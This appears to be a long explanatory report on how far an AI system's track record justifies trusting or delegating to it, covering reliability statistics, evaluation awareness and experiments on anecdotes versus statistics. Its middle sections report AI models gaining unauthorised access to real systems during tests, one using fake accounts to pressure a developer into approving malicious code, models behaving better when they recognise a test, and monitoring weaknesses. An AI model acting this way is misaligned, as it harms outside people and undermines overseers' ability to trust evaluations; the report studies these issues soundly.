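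Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with almost no idea of the rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. The observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours for the system to have a 50% chance of lasting a billion more.

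Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In one study of large systems that they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

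Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could make up the difference. A developer's history helps only modestly. If all ten earlier products met the standard and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12. Running several independently written versions of a program helps less than one might hope, because an input that is difficult for one version tends to be difficult for the others. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the system or the world it operates in. They thought that combining these sources would raise confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

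Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the argument but rejected the fixed numerical limits others had read into it. The lowest failure rate that can be demonstrated depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt in such cases is whether the simulation is realistic and the program that marks the results can be trusted, rather than whether there were enough trials.

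### Combining a track record with prior knowledge

The usual reply to such calculations is that nobody judges a car or an aircraft on mileage alone. Engineers also know how they designed it and what they have verified, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) does this for the RAND problem. Strigini is a co-author, so the paper develops the 1993 argument more than it opposes it.

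In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver". They don't need a complete prior over every possible failure rate. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

Suppose the assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. They start with odds of 9 to 1 and need 19 to 1, so the evidence only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. A car a hundred times safer than a human driver would almost certainly drive 69 million miles without a death, and a car slightly worse than a human driver would do so 47% of the time. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2.1, so 69 million miles without a death are enough, which is a quarter of RAND's 275 million.

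If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. So prior knowledge can lengthen the test as well as shorten it.

A single death can remove most of the reduction in required miles that prior confidence allows. Under the formula of Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in a stricter claim, of at most about four deaths per billion miles, needs about 186 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there is one. The increase is so large because the 90% confidence could have rested entirely on the car being almost flawless, and one death makes that belief very hard to maintain. A less cautious method would require fewer miles, but the assessor would have to justify a more detailed prior.

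The conclusion then depends on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that this reasoning can be circular. To conclude from 1,000 hours without failure that a system has even odds of running for a million, an observer must already believe that the odds are almost even. The test adds hardly any evidence, so the conclusion rests almost entirely on the initial belief.

In aviation, rail and nuclear power, prior confidence in a system's safety can draw on a verified design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that generative and frontier AI models disrupt nearly all the premises of this approach. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot yet prove the machine-learning core of a driverless car correct. They would place more of the prior confidence in simpler components around it that conventional methods may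 be able to verify, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop.

Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must then provide the rest of the reliability the plant needs. By the rule of three, testing software to the one-in-10,000 level takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is long but possible.

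The same approach works for the AI system with a $20 check and a $100,000 loss. Suppose ordinary software blocks any payment above $1,000, so a failure can cost no more than that. The failure rate then only has to be below one in 50, and showing that takes about 150 clean tasks instead of 15,000.

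## When does a good track record mislead?

A good track record misleads when future cases differ from past ones, or when some failures weren't counted. By the rule of three, 3,000 tasks with no recorded failures suggest a failure rate below one in a thousand. The rule assumes that neither problem is present, so the record may support a much weaker claim.

### The wrong reference class

The dogfights over Edwards Air Force Base gave the AI a track record in flying. A decision to launch a weapon also requires it to recognise the target, apply the rules of engagement and judge who else the weapon might hit. A mistake in any of these can make the decision wrong, however well the AI flies. Three hundred flawless dogfights would show, with 95% confidence, that the AI fails at dogfighting less than 1% of the time, but its failure rate in choosing targets could still be almost anything.

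The Air Force programme has a better argument for counting success in dogfights as evidence for gentler manoeuvres, because most of what can go wrong in gentle flying can also go wrong in a dogfight. But a six-hour patrol can fail because of bad fuel planning, which a short mock fight barely tests. Before counting success at one task as evidence for another, it helps to list the ways the second task could fail and cross out those that the first would have exposed.

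Choosing which past cases to count is what philosophers call the reference-class problem. It has no general solution, because every new case belongs to many classes at once. For example, a Waymo ride through a neighbourhood full of cyclists belongs both to the class of all Waymo rides and to the class of rides among cyclists. Crashes with cyclists are the more relevant record here, but the IIHS study had too few of them to show whether Waymo does better or worse than human drivers.

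A good average may mislead when results vary widely between settings. Waymo's improvement on human drivers was more than twice as large in Phoenix as in San Francisco, so the average is a poor guide to how its cars would perform in a city where they have never driven.

### Discounting after an update

After an update, the old version's track record is only evidence about a similar system, and the new version may differ in ways nobody intended. Businesses report that model upgrades have broken AI agents that used to work. Research findings about a model can become outdated just as quickly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an example. Earlier models had cheated on tasks about as often whether or not they knew they were being tested. Four days after writing about this, peralice found that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, cheated much less often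 when it knew it was being tested.

Starting again from zero after every update would waste real evidence, while carrying over the whole record would assume that nothing important had changed. A compromise is to count each old run as a fraction w of a run. If both versions have clean records, the 95% upper bound on the new version's failure rate is then about

3 / (w × old runs + new runs)

Suppose an AI system completes 1,000 runs without a failure and is then updated. If each of those runs counts as only a tenth of a run when estimating the new version's failure rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate rises from 0.3% to 3%.

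| Weight of each old run | What 1,000 old runs are worth | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | New clean runs needed to return to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.6% | 500 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3% | 900 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 1,000 |

How much weight to give the old version's track record after an update is a judgement, but earlier updates can inform it. If two of the last twenty updates introduced a serious fault, the chance that the next one will is about one in ten, however many clean runs the old version completed. The size of the change matters too. Correcting a spelling in a menu is hardly a reason to reduce the weight, while a new underlying model may justify a weight close to zero.

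The new version can also attempt a sample of the old tasks, preferably ones the developer didn't use to tune the update. The sample size needed depends on how large an increase in failures the test must detect. If the update made the system fail half the time, it would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing ten tasks without a failure, so ten tasks are enough to detect the problem. But ten tasks would usually miss an increase in the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, because the system would still complete all ten about 90% of the time. Ruling out an increase that small takes about 300 tasks without a failure.

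Evidence can also go out of date when the system stays the same, because its users and surroundings change. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) illustrates this with confidence that shrinks over time in proportion to e^(−λt), where the decay rate λ depends on the kind of system. The paper recommends that organisations renew their evidence at a pace set by the estimated decay rather than on a fixed schedule, but it cautions that the smooth curve is only a heuristic, since real changes are often sudden.

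Discounting older evidence at a steady rate limits how much a track record can show, however long it runs. Suppose a system completes 1,000 tasks a month without failure, and each monthly update halves the weight of all earlier tasks. The record then counts as 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … tasks, which never exceeds 2,000, so the upper bound on the failure rate can't fall below 0.15%. An organisation that needs stronger evidence has to run more tasks each month or update the system less often.

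### Errors that never reached the count

When a person supervises an AI system, the track record measures the system and the supervisor together. Suppose no error gets through in 3,000 supervised tasks, so the combined failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If the supervisor catches 95% of the system's errors, the system could still be making errors in as many as 2% of tasks. Without the supervisor, the failure rate could rise twentyfold even if the system stays the same.

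A count of crashes in Tesla's 2016 test drives would have left out the 182 times safety drivers took over. But counting every takeover as a failure would exaggerate the danger. Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover, and the results are only as accurate as the simulation.

A supervised track record is useful for delegation only if someone logs the corrections. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and measure the same 94% accuracy, but only one logs every case in which a clinician overrules the system. If both hospitals then let the AI act alone, only the one with the log could estimate from its own records how many more errors would reach patients, and it would also need to know which of the clinicians' corrections were right.

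Some failures go unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

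Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four serious incidents and no others. That is reassuring, but a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage of the search, so any blind spot in the model could also have affected the search.

An alarm can also be faulty for months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. It retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

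### Failures with a shared cause

All four Claude incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Dividing four incidents by 141,000 transcripts would therefore give a misleading rate, because this kind of incident could hardly happen in a correctly configured test and the risk per run was much higher than average in a misconfigured one. To predict the next incident, one would want to know how many test set-ups there were and how many were misconfigured.

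A track record can also mislead when an organisation runs many copies of one AI system, because the copies may all fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies work for 500 days without a failure. If the copies fail independently, that amounts to 500,000 daily trials, and each copy's failure rate is probably below six in a million per day. But if the main danger is an event that affects every copy at once, such as a new file format that they all misread, there have been only 500 trials. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each day has about a 61% chance of not happening in 500 days, and it would cause 1,000 failures on the day it happened.

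### Systems that can recognise a test

Unlike a car's brakes, an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested and act differently as a result. One example is the change peralice found in Fable 5.2, although the work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.

In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, recognising a test appeared to influence a choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the results.

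More testing of the same kind doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 tasks when it recognises a test and once in 20 when it doesn't. A million tests that it recognises will give a very precise estimate of the first rate and no information about the second. Leaving out the runs in which the model seemed to recognise the test only partly solves the problem, because those may include the runs with the strongest temptations. An unusually easy chance to do harm can look like a test.

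The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran into this difficulty when it asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

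Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains this. Improvements from training should carry over to real use, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not. It is also hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game the benchmarks for good behaviour, as Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026).

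### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was the track record of earlier Anthropic models, which suggested that severe, hidden misalignment was unlikely in the current ones. The company also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

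In METR's assessment, published in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

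METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

METR's reason for agreeing matters because a model does harm only if it both attempts something harmful and succeeds. Suppose a model attempts harm in one task out of 1,000, but only one in 10,000 of those attempts succeeds. It does harm about once in ten million tasks and has about a 90% chance of completing a million tasks without doing any. By the rule of three, those million clean tasks would put the rate of harm below three in a million with 95% confidence. Suppose a stronger model attempts harm just as often but succeeds one time in ten. It does harm once in 10,000 tasks, more than thirty times the upper bound from the weaker model's record.

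A record of attempts, including failed ones, would be a better guide to the stronger model. For a weak model that record can be fairly good, because weak models are bad at hiding their attempts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mostly agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. A stronger model may hide its attempts better, so detecting none would be weaker evidence that there were none. METR's doubts about monitoring are important because a stronger model's successful attempt would also be more dangerous.

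The limits on capability have also moved quickly. In 2025 METR accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. In June 2026 METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

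METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again found that catastrophic risk had been low. But METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. If a model's clean record depends on its limits, anyone relying on that record has to keep measuring those limits, which METR is finding more difficult.

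### Why an imperfect record may still be the best evidence

Designed tests have many of the same weaknesses. Their tasks may be the wrong reference class, a model update makes their results out of date, and a model may recognise them more easily than ordinary work. Long use in varied real conditions also includes surprises that nobody thought to put in a test. In the four Claude incidents, for example, a configuration mistake meant that Claude could reach the internet while believing it was offline. Nobody had set out to test what it would do in that situation, and the results were informative.

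A record of real use can help estimate how often new kinds of case will appear. According to the Good–Turing formula, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about f/n, where n is the number of cases so far and f is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 10,000 invoices include 40 layouts that appeared only once, about one future invoice in 250 will have a new layout. This estimate doesn't work for a test set if someone chose the mix of cases by hand.

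A large track record can also remain informative when most of it is discounted. Waymo's software changed over the several years in which it collected its 271 million miles, so suppose that each mile counts for only a tenth. That leaves about 27 million miles, with 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 102. The estimated reduction is still 82%, and the 95% interval widens only from 79–85% to about 72–90%. The cars had no driver on board to catch their errors, and there is little reason to think that they drive differently when their crashes are being recorded.

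Discounting a biased track record does not remove the bias. If a supervisor caught 95% of the errors, or the model recognised most of the tests as tests, counting only a tenth of the runs is just as misleading as counting all of them. Finding out whether anything kept an AI agent's failures out of the record therefore matters more than choosing an exact weight.

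## Do people give single cases more weight than statistics?

People sometimes give a single case more weight than statistics, but not as a general rule. Across experiments that compare stories with statistics directly, the average difference in persuasiveness is close to zero. Single cases seem to be more persuasive when a decision is personal or frightening, and people tend to be too impressed by extreme results from small samples. Most of the evidence comes from health messages and laboratory tasks, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

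### Course ratings and spinning coins

The usual starting point is an experiment by Borgida and Nisbett, published in 1977, in which undergraduates chose courses. Recommendations from a handful of other students influenced their choices, but average ratings from hundreds of students did not, according to the summary in *When and why do people act on flawed science?* (Michal, Zhong and Shah, 2021).

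Judged only by sampling error, the students should have given more weight to the average of many ratings than to the opinions of a few students. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, the mean of four ratings will be off by about half a point and the mean of 400 by about a twentieth of a point. But a fellow student can also explain what was good or bad about a course, and an average rating doesn't include that information. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the students neglected the number of ratings or wanted reasons.

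A cleaner test needs evidence that differs only in how extreme it is and how much of it there is. Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992, reprinted 2002), called these properties strength and weight. In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. In a series of trials, strength is the proportion of successes and weight is the number of trials. They argued that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

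An early version of the paper, included in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), describes a test of this. Sixteen Stanford students imagined a coin that lands on one side three times out of five when spun, without knowing which side. They then saw the results of several samples of spins and estimated from each the probability that the coin favoured heads. The correct answer was the same for four of the samples.

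| Heads | Spins | Share of heads | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 9 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 17 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 33 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The correct answer depends only on how many more heads than tails there are. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Every sample in the table has five more heads than tails, so the odds are always 1.5 to the fifth power, or 7.6 to 1. The students' answers followed the share of heads instead. Across all 12 samples, strength influenced their answers nearly six times as much as weight did, though the two should have counted equally.

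In another experiment in the series, 40 students received background information about each coin. In one case, they knew that 90% of coins of that type favoured heads, and then saw five heads in ten spins. The probability that the coin favoured heads was still 90%, because an even split is no evidence either way. The students' median answer was 60%, so they had largely set aside a good statistic in favour of a small, uninformative sample.

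A third experiment is relevant to demonstrations because a demonstration's value depends on how easily a bad system could have produced the same success. Fifty students saw nine heads in 12 spins and judged the probability that the coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads 25% of the time, the correct answer was 99.8% and the median answer was 80%. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct answer was 72% and the median answer was 75%. The students judged how well the evidence fitted the 60% hypothesis and made little use of the alternative.

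These were small studies with imaginary coins, and a later test found a much weaker effect. In *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015) rolled real dice in front of 111 participants, who then bet real money. People still gave too much importance to strength, but the average bias was about 6 percentage points, compared with 20.6 in the original. About half of the bias that first appeared in the bets came from people's dislike of risk. After correcting for that, Antoniou and colleagues found no overreaction even to small, extreme samples. Participants were too cautious about all the evidence, especially the large samples.

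Suppose one AI system succeeds on all five tasks in a demonstration, while another fails 30 of 1,000 tasks. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the first system's failure rate could be as high as 45%, while the upper bound for the second is about 4%. Someone who looks mainly at the success rate will prefer the first. The dice experiment suggests that their main mistake may be trusting the second system too little.

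### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Allen and Preiss (1997) combined the results of 15 investigations in a meta-analysis and found statistics slightly more persuasive than stories, with a correlation of 0.10. If half of all readers accept a message, that correlation means 55% of those who see statistics accept it, against 45% of those who read a story. Xu (2022), a larger meta-analysis with 65 comparisons and 13,113 participants, found a correlation of only 0.016. The 95% interval ran from −0.014 to 0.045, so there may be no average difference.

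Studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes, and opposite effects on those outcomes can average out to nearly zero. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. The proposed explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, while intentions, like stories, are more closely tied to feeling. If the same holds for AI, a manager could accept a system's failure rate as accurate and still decide based on one memorable case, which a survey of beliefs alone would not detect.

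*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that stories were more persuasive than statistics when emotional engagement was high, for example when the threat was severe, or when the issue concerned health or the reader personally. Statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low. The headline of the university's press release, "In crisis, people trust feelings over facts" (*UTA study*, Booth, 2020), omits this second finding. The kind of emotion may also matter. The Institute for PR describes experiments in which anxiety, but not sadness, made people rely more on anecdotes.

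This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is not fully consistent. Freling and colleagues count health among the subjects where stories are more persuasive, while Xu found no significant difference between stories and statistics in either health or other contexts. Xu found an advantage for stories only in narrower groups of studies, such as those on messages encouraging prevention. The more persuasive kind of evidence can also vary by topic for no obvious reason, as it did when Baesler (1997), in *Persuasive Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence*, gave 100 students messages on three topics. The students rated the statistics as more scientific and less personal, but neither quality predicted how persuasive a message was.

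Some of the confusion comes from studies of a different question, whether stories persuade people at all. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016) reports correlations of 0.17 to 0.19 between exposure to a story and agreement with it in beliefs, attitudes and intentions. That is good evidence that stories persuade people, but it doesn't show that they persuade people more than statistics would.

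The delay between seeing evidence and making a decision could also matter. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, found that the effect of new information on beliefs fades quickly, and that people remember stories better than statistics. If a committee meets a month after a presentation, a story may therefore influence it more than a statistic that was equally persuasive on the day.

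### A failure the statistics had already counted

Comparing a story with a statistic shows which delivers a message better. But people deciding whether to delegate often have both, and the two may conflict. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments on this situation.

The first three were about vitamin B-12 injections for chronic headaches. Participants read about a fictitious trial in which the injections had worked for 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some then read about Jamie, a patient in that trial who had no side effects, but whose headaches had continued and who was too unwell to play with her daughter. The 87.3% success rate already took her case into account, so her story gave readers no new reason to doubt the treatment.

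Reading about Jamie's failed treatment still changed participants' judgements. In the first experiment, with 431 participants, those who read the story thought the injections were less effective than those who saw only the statistic did, and were less willing to try them or give them to their children. The second experiment stated the 12.7% failure rate explicitly and produced similar results, although the effect on willingness to try the injections was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding the story of a patient whose treatment had worked did not reliably cancel the effect.

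By contrast, a story in which Jamie recovered made no material difference to participants who already had the statistic. Without the statistic, the same story was about as persuasive as the results of the whole trial. Participants had some reason to find it persuasive, because they knew that Jamie was in a clinical trial on her doctor's recommendation and could reasonably guess that other patients had done well too. This suggests that a successful AI demonstration matters most to people who have no track record to look at.

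In the third experiment, with 1,539 participants, Line and colleagues tried to make the statistic easier to grasp with an icon array, a picture of 100 small figures coloured by outcome. For participants who also read the anecdote, a circle marked Jamie as one of the figures whose treatment had failed. The array made people more favourable to the treatment whether or not they had read about her. It raised judgements of effectiveness by about two-thirds as much as the anecdote lowered them. But the anecdote lowered those judgements by the same amount with or without the array, so presenting the statistic more clearly did not make people discount the story.

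One objection is that participants may have assumed the story was relevant, because people don't usually mention things for no reason. Line and colleagues reply that the success story was just as prominent and had no effect when paired with the statistic. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because readers would expect a success from a treatment that works 87.3% of the time. A failure might make them wonder why the researchers chose to describe it, and conclude that the trial's headline figure was too optimistic.

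The fourth experiment partly addressed this by showing the anecdote first, followed by several pages of medical information. It had 1,408 participants and used real patients' accounts of epidurals, hormonal contraceptive coils and tests for human papillomavirus (HPV). Negative accounts again made people less favourable, but the effects were much smaller than in the B-12 experiments and weakest for the HPV test. The icon arrays had little effect this time, perhaps because they were a small part of a long document. Unlike Jamie's story, these accounts described side effects, such as months of pain after a coil was inserted. A patient can learn something from such an account even after reading that the coil prevents pregnancy in 998 women out of 1,000.

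Other experiments have found no clear effect of a single anecdote. Michal and colleagues gave 87 undergraduates two invented news articles about studies of teaching methods. According to one study, exercising during lessons helped students learn a language, and according to the other, a tidy classroom improved test scores. Both studies had deliberate flaws, such as letting participants choose their own group. Each student read one article with a supporting anecdote and one without.

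On a five-point scale, the students' average willingness to use a method in their own teaching was 3.62 with an anecdote and 3.60 without. They rated the evidence slightly higher with an anecdote, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. An earlier study that Michal and colleagues had hoped to replicate did find that anecdotes made flawed research more persuasive.

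The students' existing beliefs had a larger influence. They rated the evidence for tidy classrooms as weaker than the evidence for exercise (2.60 versus 3.29), yet they were more willing to tidy the classroom (3.87 versus 3.25). A second experiment added virtual-reality lessons, which people found plausible, and naps at school, which they did not. People again preferred the plausible methods and gave the quality of the evidence less weight than they should have. Frank Kendall's remark that his flight had "reinforced my belief" fits this pattern. Someone who already expects AI to work may not need a demonstration or a track record, and a skeptic may discount both.

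### When is it reasonable to prefer the single case?

A single case can deserve more weight than a statistic based on many cases when the statistic comes from someone with an interest in the result. In the earlier example of systems that succeed 99% or 30% of the time, 1,000 reported successes should not change the buyer's estimate of which system they have if the seller could have picked tasks that either system would pass. One task that the buyer picks at random from their own work is more informative, because the 30% system is 70 times as likely to fail it.

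This argument supports the buyer's own test, but not a demonstration by the seller, who could also have picked that task. Distrust doesn't seem to explain the reaction to Jamie's story either. Line and colleagues asked participants how reliable they thought pharmaceutical companies' results were, and found no sign that the anecdote affected sceptics more.

A single case may also come from a more relevant group than the statistic does. A treatment that works for 873 of 1,000 patients could fail for all 100 who share a particular condition. A patient with that condition should pay close attention to what happened to even one other patient who has it. Similarly, an office that receives mostly handwritten forms would learn more from trying an AI system on a few of them than from the system's average score across all documents. The similarity has to be relevant to the outcome, so feeling sympathy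 for Jamie is no evidence that a reader's own headaches would respond as hers did.

Finally, a case can show how something goes wrong, which a success rate cannot do. After Covid-19 vaccines were introduced, women reported changes in their menstrual cycles, and Line and colleagues note that later research confirmed the side effect. Even a large trial will not measure a side effect that researchers do not ask participants about. The Claude incidents likewise revealed a faulty test set-up that a count of completed tests would not have shown.

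People can reasonably respond to a new kind of failure before they know how common it is, especially if pausing would cause little disruption and the harm would be permanent. But a single case doesn't show how often the failure happens. Investigators can learn what to look for in the logs from a detailed account of how an AI agent deleted a customer's files, but they need the logs themselves to find out whether this happens once a week or once in a million tasks.

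### From reading a story to watching a machine

Psychologists call information vivid when it is "concrete, imagery-provoking, and emotionally rich", a definition that *Beyond the Obvious* takes from Nisbett and Ross. A live demonstration is concrete and easy to picture, and some evidence suggests that seeing has more effect than reading. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015), a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 9,330 participants, found that health stories had a small persuasive effect overall. The effect was significant for audio and video but not for print. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) likewise found that video strengthened the effect of stories on how people perceived environmental risks. Experiments with written anecdotes may therefore underestimate the influence of a demonstration.

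Emotional engagement is less predictable. A demonstration of invoice-sorting software may be vivid without being frightening or personal, and if Freling and colleagues are right, its audience should be fairly receptive to statistics. A passenger in a driverless car or a pilot in an AI-flown fighter has much more at stake. The same person could weigh the evidence differently in the cockpit than when signing the contract.

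Watching a machine work also provides better evidence than most anecdotes about patients. Headaches often go away without treatment, so one recovery is weak evidence that B-12 works, but a car doesn't drive ten miles through traffic by coincidence. The drive is good evidence that the car can handle traffic, but it is a mistake to treat it as equally good evidence that the car does so reliably.

Experts may be more tempted to make that mistake. Tversky describes an experiment with Heath in which people who considered themselves experts on football or politics predicted the results of games and elections. They could then bet on their own predictions or on a lottery that, by their own estimates, offered the same chance of winning. In their own field they preferred to bet on their predictions, even though these came true about 60% of the time and the lottery paid out about 70% of the time. This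 cost them roughly 15% of their expected winnings. A test pilot or senior programmer who has watched an AI system at work might also be inclined to trust their own impression over a table of results.

The biggest weakness in this evidence is that it mostly covers what people say rather than what they do. Participants in the B-12 experiments never had to have an injection, and the students who favoured tidy classrooms didn't have to tidy one. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* drew on 40 sets of results for attitudes but only five for behaviour, with 978 participants. Most of these experiments also gave people a single case or a ready-made statistic, whereas people who work with a machine see its successes and failures one after another. People can choose differently when they learn probabilities from that kind of experience than when they are told them, which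 psychologists call the description–experience gap.

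## What makes people hand decisions to an AI in experiments?

In experiments, people hand decisions to an AI mainly when they believe it is accurate. Giving them an accuracy figure strengthens that belief, but seeing the AI's results on tasks they have just done themselves usually affects their behavior more. People also carry their impression of an AI from one kind of task to another, even when it is much worse at the second.

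### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on how readily people follow a model's advice. In the first, 1,994 online workers read descriptions of 40 speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each answer, the worker saw the model's prediction and could switch to it. Some workers read nothing about the model's accuracy, while the rest read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set. Everyone saw the same model predictions, so any difference between these groups had to come from the stated figure.

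Workers who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate were more willing to switch to its prediction when they disagreed with it. Over the first 20 dates, the stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often workers switched. A screen then showed each worker their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4%. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference before or after the feedback.

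The workers may have given the feedback too much weight. Sixteen correct answers out of 20 favour a 70% accurate model over a 90% accurate one by only about 1.5 to 1. Yet after the feedback, workers who had read that the model was 70% accurate no longer switched significantly less often than those who had read 90% or 95%. They may have doubted that a score on other people's dates applied to these ones, which would have been a fair reason to discount the stated accuracy.

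In the second experiment, 757 workers read an accuracy figure of 60% or 90%, and the model then got either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 dates right. The stated figure still mattered after a perfect score, but Yin and colleagues could no longer detect its effect after a score of 11. This time the workers had good reason to disregard the 90% figure, because a model that is right 90% of the time would score 11 or lower only about once in 17,000 tries. In the third experiment, with 1,042 workers, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%. Both the stated figure and the observed score affected switching, even when the model had scored only 11.

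Yin and colleagues also looked at how individual workers changed after the feedback. Workers seemed to compare the model's score with their own and to trust the model more if it had beaten them, unless its score was far below the stated figure. If so, how much people delegate depends partly on how well they think they would do themselves, so someone who is doing badly can end up trusting a mediocre AI and an expert may turn down a good one.

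In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same speed-dating task to compare stated and observed accuracy directly. They told each of 1,224 workers that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate, then showed them that it had got either 11 or 19 of the first 20 dates right. Each prediction also came with a confidence score, which was below 80% for some groups and above 80% for others. The table gives the effect of each difference on the last 20 dates, in standard deviations.

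| Difference between groups | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust | Belief that a prediction was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy, 95% or 55% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
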